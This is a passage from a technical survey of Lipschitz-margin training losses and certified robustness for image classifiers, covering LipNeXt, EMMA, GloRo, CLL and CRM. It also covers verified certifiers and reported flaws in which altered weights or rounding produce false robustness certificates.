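Returning the held-out images to training raised certified accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chiron and colleagues argue that this step cannot harm generalization because an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance shrinks as images are added. But a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, and on CIFAR-100 the calibration error rose from 1.52% to 1.61%.

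### LipNeXt and the return to EMMA

In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues trained the strongest recent 1-Lipschitz network with EMMA rather than a fixed offset. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by updating them along the set of orthogonal matrices, and it replaces convolutions with operations that shift some channels by one position.

Since the layers below the last one are 1-Lipschitz, the class-pair bound K_yi is the distance between two rows of last-layer weights, which is at most √2. EMMA therefore adds at most √2·ε to any wrong logit. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for each test radius and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The largest possible addition was 0.30 for a test radius of 36/255 and 2.12 for a test radius of 1. For the smaller datasets, they followed the recipe of the improved LiResNet from late 2023, which had a maximum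 training radius of 108/255. If they kept that setting, the largest possible addition was 0.60, less than half the AOL offset.

The results below are for their largest networks in each setting.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
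| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the network trained for that radius certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. At 36/255, it certified 41.2%, only 0.5 points more than a BRONet with 86 million parameters that Lai and colleagues trained with logit annealing and two million generated images.

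The 2022 AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 among the networks that Hu and colleagues compared without generated images. It certifies 49.0%, while a smaller LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 45.9%. The AOL network's clean accuracy is lower, at 71.6% compared with 81.5%. Its target radius of 1 was more than twice LipNeXt's probable maximum, which would favour large radii over clean accuracy, as in Prach and Lampert's own sweep.

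Hu and colleagues didn't train LipNeXt with a fixed offset, so we can't tell from their results whether EMMA is the better loss for a 1-Lipschitz network. They did find that making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, with EMMA as the loss throughout, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 ImageNet classes.

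## An audited certifier: when the Lipschitz estimate is too low

Every certified radius depends on a Lipschitz bound that software computes. If the bound is too low, the radius is too large. Suppose a network's Lipschitz constant is 2.0 but the software returns 1.8. For the running example's margin of 1.0, the certified radius is then 1.0/(√2·1.8), or 0.393, instead of 0.354. A perturbation of length 0.393 could shrink the gap between the top two logits by up to 1.11, which is more than the margin.

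*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published for globally robust (GloRo) networks. It also presents a replacement certifier with a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

### What the proof covers

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a language that checks a proof that each routine meets its specification. It first computes an upper bound on each layer's norm and combines these into the class-pair bounds K_yi, which it needs to do only once per network. It then takes a list of logits and a radius ε, and checks whether the top logit exceeds each of the others by more than K_yi·ε.

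The proof covers the code as well as the formula. If the second stage certifies a list of logits, then for any input that produces those logits, every input within ε of it receives the same class. The proof assumes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices without proving them, and it treats the network as computing in exact arithmetic.

The proof is about a short program, not a particular network, so it doesn't get harder as networks grow. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds regardless of network size.

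### Three flaws in the GloRo code

The most serious flaw was in power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 after every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the GloRo code divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. This is harmless unless the length is tiny. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step produces a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, and the division gives it a length of 0.09 instead of 1. Further steps shrink it again. The code's estimate for this layer was 9.43·10⁻⁶, below the true norm of 10⁻⁵.

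Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. With ReLU in between, the changes cancel, so the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But a layer that starts with a norm of 1 has a squared norm below 10⁻⁹ after 15 halvings, and the code starts to badly underestimate the layer's norm.

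For the altered network, the GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Leino and colleagues reached 62.8% at that radius in 2021, with a network trained for the purpose. The researchers found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the certified test inputs, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test inputs can be robust at 1.58.

A programming error caused this failure, and triggering it required deliberately altered weights. The researchers describe how someone could exploit it by publishing a network with false robustness claims that the GloRo code would appear to confirm.

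The second flaw affected inputs with tied logits. The code compares the predicted class's logit with the highest inflated logit among the other classes. To exclude the predicted class from those competitors, it excluded every class tied for the highest logit. If all the logits were equal, no competitor remained and the code certified the input at any radius, even though the input lay on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose logits are all zero. The researchers found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

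The third flaw came from the limited precision of floating-point arithmetic. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified every input at every radius.

### Why power iteration gives no upper bound

Correcting these errors would still not make the estimate a proven upper bound, because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. Running it for longer after training only narrows the gap.

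*How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (Prach, 2025) raises the same problem for networks that use power iteration to make each layer 1-Lipschitz. The estimated norms support guarantees only if power iteration has converged. For example, if a layer's weights have norm 2.0 but the estimate is 1.8, dividing by the estimate leaves a norm of 1.11. With ten such layers, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 2.87 instead of 1.

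Power iteration can appear to have converged when it has not. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), used earlier to illustrate the method, has a norm of 6.71. If the starting vector is (0.707, −0.707), every step gives an estimate of 2.24, because this vector has no component in the direction that the matrix stretches most. A random starting vector almost certainly has some component in that direction, but it may be small. If it is a millionth of the other component, the estimate stays at 2.24 for the first four steps and reaches 6.71 only by the eighth. Stopping when the estimate first seems to settle would give a bound that is a third of the true norm.

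Small errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is 10.6% too large. The certificate may still be true, because the product bound is usually loose and the slack may cover the error, but the calculation doesn't prove that it does.

### What training can tolerate

An underestimate does much less harm during training. Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·c·L to the wrong logits, where c is the target radius. If the software underestimates L by 10%, the added margin is the same as a correct L would give for a target of 0.9c. A network meant to reach a radius of 0.5 is then trained for 0.45, and the user can compensate by raising the target.

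The errors also tend to shrink as training continues, because each step of power iteration starts from the vector saved at the previous weight update. *1 Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) also recommends this shortcut.

Tsuzuku and colleagues describe an exception, the batch normalization layer. It multiplies each channel separately, so once the power iteration vector points along a single channel, further steps can't turn it towards another. Suppose two channels have multipliers of 3 and 1, and the vector settles on the first. If training then changes the multipliers to 1 and 4, the estimate falls to 1 although the norm has risen to 4. To avoid this, they added a little noise to the vector at every step when they applied power iteration to such a layer alone.

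In certification, by contrast, one bound that is too low can invalidate certificates for every input. But the certifier only has to compute the bound once, so it can use a slower method. Tobler and colleagues consider the GloRo code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for safety- or security-critical uses.

### An upper bound that holds with high probability

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues gave a way to turn power iteration into a probabilistic upper bound. Let R_k be the estimate of the squared norm after k steps from a random Gaussian start, and let n be the number of input values. Define Δ_k = n·(R_k − R_{k−1}). Then, with probability above 1 − √(2/π), or about 0.2, the squared norm exceeds R_k by less than

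(Δ_k + √(Δ_k·(4R_k + Δ_k))) / 2

If the estimate is still rising, Δ_k is large and so is the allowance. For the matrix above, starting from (1, 0), the upper bound is 7.08 after the third step and 6.75 after the fourth, while the true norm is 6.71. For a layer with thousands of inputs, the factor n multiplies the last change by thousands, so the estimate must barely change between steps before the bound becomes useful.

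A probability of 0.2 is too low to rely on, because an unlucky start can make the estimate settle too early. Running many independent starts and keeping the highest of their upper bounds addresses this, since the result is too low only if every start fails. With 128 starts, the probability of failure is at most (2/π)⁶⁴, which is below 10⁻¹². Even for a network with 28 such layers, the chance that any bound is too low is below 10⁻¹¹.

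Tsuzuku and colleagues also suggest singular value decomposition, which computes all of a matrix's singular values. It works better for dense layers of moderate size than for convolutions, whose full matrices can have billions of entries.

### Gram iteration: bounds from above

The simplest upper bound on a spectral norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be less than the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. But on the networks that Murray tested in later work, the Frobenius norm was between 4 and 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Multiplied across the layers, these errors made the bound at least 10,000 times too large, which would leave no useful certificates.

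Gram iteration tightens this bound. It replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and then repeats the operation on the result. The largest singular value soon dominates the Frobenius norm. After n rounds, taking the square root n times gives an upper bound on the original norm:

‖M‖ ≤ (‖A_n‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ), where A₀ = M and A_{k+1} = A_kᵀA_k

For the same matrix, the two methods approach the norm from opposite sides.

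| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |
| Exact norm | 6.7082 | 6.7082 |

Stopping Gram iteration early leaves the bound too high, so the certificates are smaller than necessary but still valid.

Tobler and colleagues run the iteration with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable, they rescale the matrix in each round, cut its entries to 16 decimal places, and add an upper bound on the error this causes. They also round every square root up.

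The certifier was tested on dense ReLU networks without bias terms, trained with the GloRo loss. The certified share below counts every certified test input, even if the network misclassifies it.

| Dataset and radius | Certified share, GloRo code | Certified share, verified | Certified accuracy, verified | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
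| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Any underestimates by the GloRo code affected at most 0.3% of the test inputs here, so the unverified figures were almost right for these ordinarily scaled networks. The experiment didn't include convolutional or residual networks, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the larger networks in the literature.

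*1 Lipschitz Layers Compared* says that the Fantastic Four upper bound for convolutions is generally not tight and doesn't give good results when used directly.

### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating point, usually 32-bit (float32). Rounding can shift the logits by a small amount that doesn't shrink as two inputs get closer, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. In 2026, Murray investigated whether the slack in the Lipschitz bound is large enough to cover these shifts.

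The verified certifier can still issue false certificates. A search close to the decision boundaries of the same three networks found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates. The radii were about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶, or 0.0004 to 0.009 with 16-bit numbers. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates for the float32 networks.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the effect much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and changed the output layer's biases to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers just above a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image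 within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed others.

### The corrected check and its cost

Murray's corrected certifier keeps the exact network's Lipschitz bound and subtracts two allowances for rounding. It certifies an input if, for every wrong class i,

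F_y − F_i − K_yi·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

E_centre is an upper bound on how much rounding can have changed the observed gap at the input itself, and E_ball is the same bound for every other input within the radius. The certifier computes both by tracking the largest possible rounding error through the layers, and it also checks that no number becomes too large to store.

In the running example, K_yi·ε is 0.849 at radius 0.3, which leaves 0.151 of the margin for rounding. That is enough for two allowances of 0.05 but not for two of 0.1.

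Before deployment, a user can reduce the allowances by also running the network with 64-bit numbers (float64) and measuring how much its values differ from the float32 ones. The table gives certified accuracy for float32 networks with and without these measurements. EMNIST, shown in two versions, is a set of handwritten characters, and HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Corrected check | With measurements |
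|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The corrected check lowered certified accuracy by less than four percentage points everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the certified accuracy was lost. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the whole input vector, while K_yi·ε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10 the input length was about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. That network has the same architecture and lost only 0.8 points, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Most of the CIFAR-10 loss probably reflects cautious allowances, since the attack had found no false certificates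 for the unaltered network at this radius.

The correction did not reduce the number of inputs certified for networks running in float64, but with 16-bit numbers the certifier could not certify any. The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified no inputs for the networks with altered biases.

Murray also sped up the norm calculation by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven limit on its rounding error. The CIFAR-10 bounds took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours. Certifying an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

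He checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a Python program without a machine-checked proof. It handles only dense ReLU networks, so it can't yet check the convolutional and residual networks used in most published results for Lipschitz-margin losses.

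## How the methods choose the margin and how closely they follow the certificate

The losses in this table all use Lipschitz certificates, but they require different margins, and only some let training meet the requirement by lowering the Lipschitz bound. Certified radius maximization (CRM; Fazlyab et al., 2023) leaves the logits unchanged and directly rewards a larger certified radius.

| Loss | What it changes | Lipschitz bound | Gradient through the bound | Target radius during training | Loss of an uncertified image |
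|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMT | Adds √2·c·L to every wrong logit | Whole network, L | Yes | Rises to c over five epochs | At least log 2 |
| GloRo | Adds a class ⊥ with the highest inflated logit | Class pair, K_yi | Yes | Rises on a logarithmic schedule | Above log 2 |
| EMMA | Adds ε·K_yi to each wrong logit, or less if that reaches a tie | Class pair | Yes, but not through the clipped radius | Rises to twice the test radius by halfway | At least log 2 |
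| CLL | Divides each gap by σ·K_yi and subtracts 2ε/σ | Class pair | Yes | Fixed in most runs | At least log 2 |
| AOL loss | Subtracts u from the true logit | Fixed at 1 by the layers | None | Fixed at u/√2 | At least t·log 2 |
| Logit annealing | Subtracts ξ from the true logit | Fixed at 1 in most layers | Only in layers without a fixed norm | Fixed at ξ/√2 | At least T·log 2 / 2^β |
| CRM | Adds a reward for a larger radius | Class pair | Yes | Reward stops at a radius r₀ | No useful minimum |

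In the last column, an image is uncertified if its certified radius does not exceed the target, which is 2ε for CLL's multiclass formula. The minimums hold only if the Lipschitz bound is valid.

The GloRo entry refers to plain cross-entropy with the extra class ⊥. If the network classifies an image correctly but cannot certify it, the logit of ⊥ is at least as high as that of the true class, and the other classes also have some probability, so the loss is above log 2. If the network misclassifies the image, both ⊥ and the predicted class have logits at least as high as that of the true class, so the loss is at least log 3, or 1.10.

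### What a low average loss guarantees

The log 2 bound extends to losses with a temperature or an annealing factor. Let q be the probability of the true class after the loss has applied its offset and temperature. For an uncertified image, at least one wrong class has as much probability as the true class, so q is at most one half. The general form of the loss is

ℓ = t · (1 − q)^β · (−log q)

Both (1 − q)^β and −log q shrink as q grows, so an uncertified image has its lowest possible loss at q = 1/2. That minimum is t·log 2 / 2^β. If u is the share of uncertified training images, then

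u ≤ average loss · 2^β / (t · log 2)

Only the factor t in front of the loss affects this constant, and it just changes the units. A temperature inside softmax does not affect the constant, but it does affect how much a single bad image can weaken the guarantee. The last column below is the loss of a two-class image exactly on the decision boundary, divided by the minimum loss of an uncertified image.

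| Loss and settings | Minimum loss if uncertified | Average loss that guarantees at most 10% uncertified | Loss on the boundary, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 0.693 | 0.069 | 1.0 |
| LMT, c = 0.5, L = 2 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 2.4 |
| CLL, p = 0.15 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 5.0 |
| AOL loss, t = 1/4, u = √2 | 0.173 | 0.017 | 8.2 |
| Logit annealing, T = 0.75, ξ = 2, β = 0 | 0.520 | 0.052 | 3.9 |
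| Logit annealing, T = 0.75, ξ = 2, β = 5 | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 90 |

With β = 5, one image on the boundary raises the average as much as 90 images that only just miss the target. The bound is then practically useless unless nearly every image is certified. With any of these losses, counting the certified training images directly is more informative and takes only one evaluation per image.

### When training and certification use different bounds

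A loose Lipschitz bound in training acts like a larger target radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues published a training algorithm that uses √2·L, but they measured certified radii with the class-pair bound K_yi. Since K_yi is never larger than √2·L, an image that reaches the target radius in training has a certified radius at least that large, and often larger.

√2·L can be much larger than K_yi. In the CIFAR-10 network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained, K_yi averaged 11.3 over all pairs of classes, while √2·L was 23.4. If a loss used √2·L to require a radius of 0.141 from this network, an average pair would need a class-pair radius of about 0.29. In their MNIST network, the two bounds differed by a factor of 6.5.

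Errors in power iteration have the opposite effect, because underestimates reduce the required margin. When Fazlyab and colleagues increased the number of power iterations per update from one to ten, certified accuracy on MNIST rose from 57.9% to 62.0%. On CIFAR-10, results with one, two, five and ten iterations differed by less than a percentage point.

### Training radii and test radii

Researchers train most networks for a larger radius than the one they test. The standard test radius is 36/255 (0.141), and many papers also report results at 108/255 (0.424).

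| Method and experiment | Target radius in training | Test radius |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo, as retrained for comparison with CLL | 0.15 | 0.141 to 0.424 |
| CLL, CIFAR-10, 4C3F and 6C2F | 0.30 (ε = 0.15) | 0.141 to 0.424 |
| CLL, CIFAR-10, LipConv-20 and CPL-XL | 0.50 (ε = 0.25) | 0.141 to 0.424 |
| CLL, Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | 1.0 or 2.0 (ε = 0.5 or 1.0) | 0.141 to 0.424 |
| CLL, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SLL-XL | 2.0 (ε = 1.0) | 0.141 to 0.424 |
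| EMMA, CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.282 | 0.141 |
| AOL loss | 1.0 | 0.141 to 1.0 |
| Logit annealing, BRONet | 1.41 | 0.141 to 0.424 |
| CRM, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.2 (r₀) | 0.141 |
| CRM, MNIST | 2.2 (r₀) | 1.58 |

Two methods therefore can't be compared by their papers' ε values alone. When Losch and colleagues set ε to 0.15 for both GloRo and CLL, the printed multiclass formula required twice the radius from CLL as from GloRo.

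A larger target can protect test images close to a training image, but almost no real test images are close enough to benefit. If a training image has certified radius R, the margin at another image of the same class a distance d away is smaller by at most √2·L·d, so that image has a certified radius of at least R − d. A training image certified at 0.282 would thus guarantee a radius of 0.141 for every image of its class within 0.141 of it. Even two CIFAR photographs that differ by a single brightness step in every colour value are 0.217 apart.

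A more practical reason for a larger target is that the loss keeps widening margins that already pass the certification test, which leaves room for test images to have smaller margins than training images. For a two-class image with a certified radius of exactly 0.141 and the AOL temperature of 1/4, the gradient that widens the margin is at 50% of its maximum with a target of 0.141, 69% with a target of 0.282, and 99% with a target of 1.

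A larger ε lowers clean accuracy. Losch and colleagues varied ε on Tiny-ImageNet with the 8C2F network and one random seed. The table shows their results for a slack of p = 0.01. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that the network also certified at 36/255.

| ε | Loss scale, 1/σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified share of correct |
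|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 35.3 | 45.4% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 21.2 | 43.0% | 23.4% | 6.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 39.7% | 25.9% | 10.7% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 7.1 | 36.4% | 25.6% | 12.4% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 5.3 | 35.1% | 25.7% | 13.2% | 73% |

Raising ε beyond 0.5 increased the share of correct predictions that could be certified but reduced the number of correct predictions. These effects cancelled at a test radius of 36/255, so certified accuracy stayed flat, but at 108/255 it was still rising. The best target ε depends on the test radius and on how much clean accuracy the user is willing to lose.

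But this sweep does not isolate the effect of the target radius. With p fixed, σ grows in proportion to ε, so the loss also becomes less sharply curved as ε increases. Prach and Lampert's sweep for the AOL loss has the same problem. Losch and colleagues also varied p, so their results allow different targets to be compared at nearly the same scale.

| Loss scale, 1/σ | Target, 2ε | p | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
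|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 42.0% | 25.1% | 7.9% |
| 15.2 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 40.7% | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 37.1% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| 7.1 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 36.4% | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 37.2% | 25.9% | 12.0% |

At a scale of about 15, doubling the target from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 1.5 points. At a scale of about 7, doubling it from 1.0 to 2.0 changed almost nothing. According to the loss formula, a two-class image certified at 0.424 already receives 99% of the maximum push at a scale of 7.4 and a target of 1.0, so a larger target can hardly increase that push. Most of the effect in the previous table therefore comes from the scale of the loss rather than the target.

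One sign that the target is too large is that clean accuracy keeps falling while certified accuracy at the test radius no longer rises. Low training accuracy is another sign, because it shows the network is underfitting. With losses that can lower L, the bound may also shrink until the decision boundary is nearly straight, as it did for GloRo on the two-moons data.

### Varying the target over time and between examples

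LMT's warm-up and EMMA's schedule both start with a small target, so that the network can learn to classify before it has to certify. Losch and colleagues write that CLL does not need such a schedule for ε. However, for the 8C2F network on Tiny-ImageNet they divided the normalized gaps by an extra factor that rose from 0.01 to 1 during training. With this factor, written b, an image meets the loss's requirement when

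κ_i / (b·σ) > 2ε/σ, or κ_i > 2·b·ε

The effective target therefore also started at 1% of its final value. According to the printed schedule, it reached half its final value after about 53 of the 800 epochs. In effect, this was a warm-up for the target, combined with a loss that was much sharper at the start.

With GloRo's target held fixed, CLL reached high certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in fewer epochs than GloRo. But GloRo normally uses a rising target, so this comparison does not show whether CLL trains faster than GloRo's usual recipe.

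α scaling and EMMA's clipping vary the requirement between examples, by asking less of images that are still far from the target. These adjustments change the order in which training deals with the images. An image still has to reach the same final radius before the loss treats it as fully certified.

### Separate radii for pairs of classes

A class-pair bound changes the margin needed for a given radius, but it does not make that radius larger for more serious mistakes. The separate target for each pair that Tsuzuku and colleagues suggested in 2018 would do this. If c_yi is the radius within which class y must not become class i, the loss is

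ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i − F_y + c_yi·K_yi))

In the running example, K_yi is 2.83 for both wrong classes, and the gaps are 1.0 for the second class and 2.5 for the third. Suppose a mistake involving the third class is serious, and the user requires a radius of 0.8 against it but only 0.3 against the second class. The required margins are 2.26 for the third class and 0.85 for the second, and the image meets both. It would fail a uniform target radius of 0.5 because its gap to the second class, the less important one, is too small.

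The log 2 argument still works, but it now limits the share of images that miss at least one of their pairwise targets. The certificate also proves that no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can lift the third class above the first, while the ordinary certified radius remains 0.354. Standard certified accuracy uses only the smaller number, so researchers would have to report results for each pair, or weight failures by how serious they are, to see the benefit.

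Targets for the same two classes also limit each other, just as the certified radii of two images from different classes do. If an image of a person and an image of a cat are 1.0 apart, and the image of the person must have a radius of 0.7 against the "cat" class, the image of the cat can have a radius of at most 0.3 against the "person" class. When one mistake is worse than its reverse, the separate targets move the boundary away from the class that needs more protection.

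The main experiments with EMMA, CLL and CRM use one target for all pairs of classes, so they do not test the suggestion.

### Rewarding the certified radius directly

CRM adds a term to ordinary cross-entropy instead of inflating the logits. Fazlyab and colleagues object to rewarding the logit margin alone because a network can change rapidly near the decision boundary, so even a large margin can disappear within a short distance. In their view, adding a separate penalty on the whole network's Lipschitz constant is less direct, since it relies on the looser bound √2·L.

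The certified radius is the smallest of the ratios κ_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_yi. A minimum depends on only one class at a time, so CRM replaces it with a smooth version:

R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠y} e^(−t·κ_i)

Here t controls the smoothing and is not a temperature for the logits. R_soft is at most the certified radius and falls below it by no more than log(N − 1)/t, where N is the number of classes. With ten classes and t = 5, the difference can be as large as 0.44. The running example has κ values of 0.354 and 0.884, so its R_soft is 0.340 at t = 5. With this smoothing, competing classes with similar radii all receive part of the push, much as they do in EMMA.

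For a correctly classified image, the full loss is

ℓ = cross-entropy − λ·R_soft while R ≤ r₀, and cross-entropy alone once R > r₀

The weight λ sets the strength of the reward. CRM requires no particular margin, but r₀ still acts as a kind of target because the reward has no effect on training once the radius exceeds it. The formula also makes the displayed average loss a poor guide to how many images are certified. On CIFAR-10, with λ = 15 and r₀ = 0.2, the reward can lower an image's loss by 3 when its radius is just below 0.2. Once the radius passes 0.2, the reward vanishes and the loss jumps up, although the image is now more robust. This jump does not affect training because the gradient on either side does not reflect it.

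In LMT, a large Lipschitz bound L increases the required margin, which pushes L down strongly. In CRM, the logit gap is divided by the Lipschitz bound K_yi to give its contribution to the radius, so the reward has little influence when K_yi is large. This may explain why, with t = 5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 64.2% at λ = 15 but 0.0% at λ = 5, even though clean accuracy at λ = 5 was 82.9%. Fazlyab and colleagues also had to begin with ordinary training, for one epoch on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. Without it, the network trained poorly or not at all, but in some cases too much of it also prevented robust training.

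The experiments with r₀ are a cleaner test of the training radius than the CLL sweep, because λ and t stayed the same. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a test radius of 0.141.

| r₀ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75.7% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 61.0% |

The best value was about 1.4 times the test radius, as it was on MNIST (2.2 for a test radius of 1.58). On Tiny-ImageNet, 0.15 was slightly better than 0.2. Each setting was run with one seed, so the small differences near each peak are not reliable, but larger values clearly reduced clean accuracy.

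CRM's main results also depended on LipLT, a tighter way of computing the Lipschitz bound. It splits ReLU into half its input plus a remainder with a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. For two linear layers W₀ and W₁ with ReLU between them, the bound becomes

½·‖W₁W₀‖ + ½·‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖

In the earlier example of a loose product bound, where two matrices cancel each other out, LipLT lowers the bound from 4 to ½·1 + ½·4 = 2.5. For a CRM network on MNIST, the product bound certified barely 1% of the images at radius 1.58, while LipLT certified a large share.

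In 2023, CRM reached a certified accuracy of 63.4% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 and 64.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Fazlyab and colleagues report a lead of 7.5 points on MNIST, but their table lists GloRo at 50.1%, and Leino and colleagues had already reached 62.8%. CRM's lead over that result is 0.6 points. Fazlyab and colleagues describe CRM as on par with the best methods on Tiny-ImageNet, although it certified 18.0% and the best network in their table certified 23.4%. LipNeXt has since far surpassed CRM's results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

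### Which comparisons isolate the loss

A difference in certified accuracy is most informative about the loss when the network and training data stay the same. Few published comparisons come close to changing only the loss.

| Comparison | Network and data | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA and the TRADES version of GloRo | Same | Little beyond the losses' own settings |
| CLL and GloRo on 4C3F and 8C2F | Same | Radius schedule; tuning of ε and p |
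| CLL and the original losses on 1-Lipschitz networks | Nearly the same | Last layer without a fixed norm; tuning |
| Logit annealing and plain cross-entropy | Same | Offset and temperature added together |
| CRM and GloRo on 6C2F | Similar network, same dataset | Lipschitz bound and training recipe |
| CRM and the AOL or SLL networks | Different networks, same dataset | Layers, size, bound and training recipe |

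Hu and colleagues' comparison of EMMA with TRADES comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss, and it found gains of between 0.1 and about 1.5 points. Larger gains elsewhere usually come with other changes. For example, a network that Losch and colleagues trained with CLL on Tiny-ImageNet matched the clean accuracy of LBDN, another Lipschitz-bounded network, and certified 25.3% of images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 24.7% for LBDN. The CLL network had 4.3 million parameters and LBDN had 39 million, so the result shows that a much smaller network can compete but not how much the loss contributed.

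Baselines taken from earlier papers add further uncertainty. When Losch and colleagues retrained GloRo's 8C2F network on Tiny-ImageNet with their own code, its certified accuracy was 23.9% instead of the published 22.4%. That 1.5-point difference is three quarters as large as CLL's 2.0-point gain over the retrained network. The published figures also vary between papers. Losch and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 58.4% for GloRo's 6C2F network on CIFAR-10, as do Fazlyab and colleagues, while Hu and colleagues list 60.0% with the same clean accuracy.
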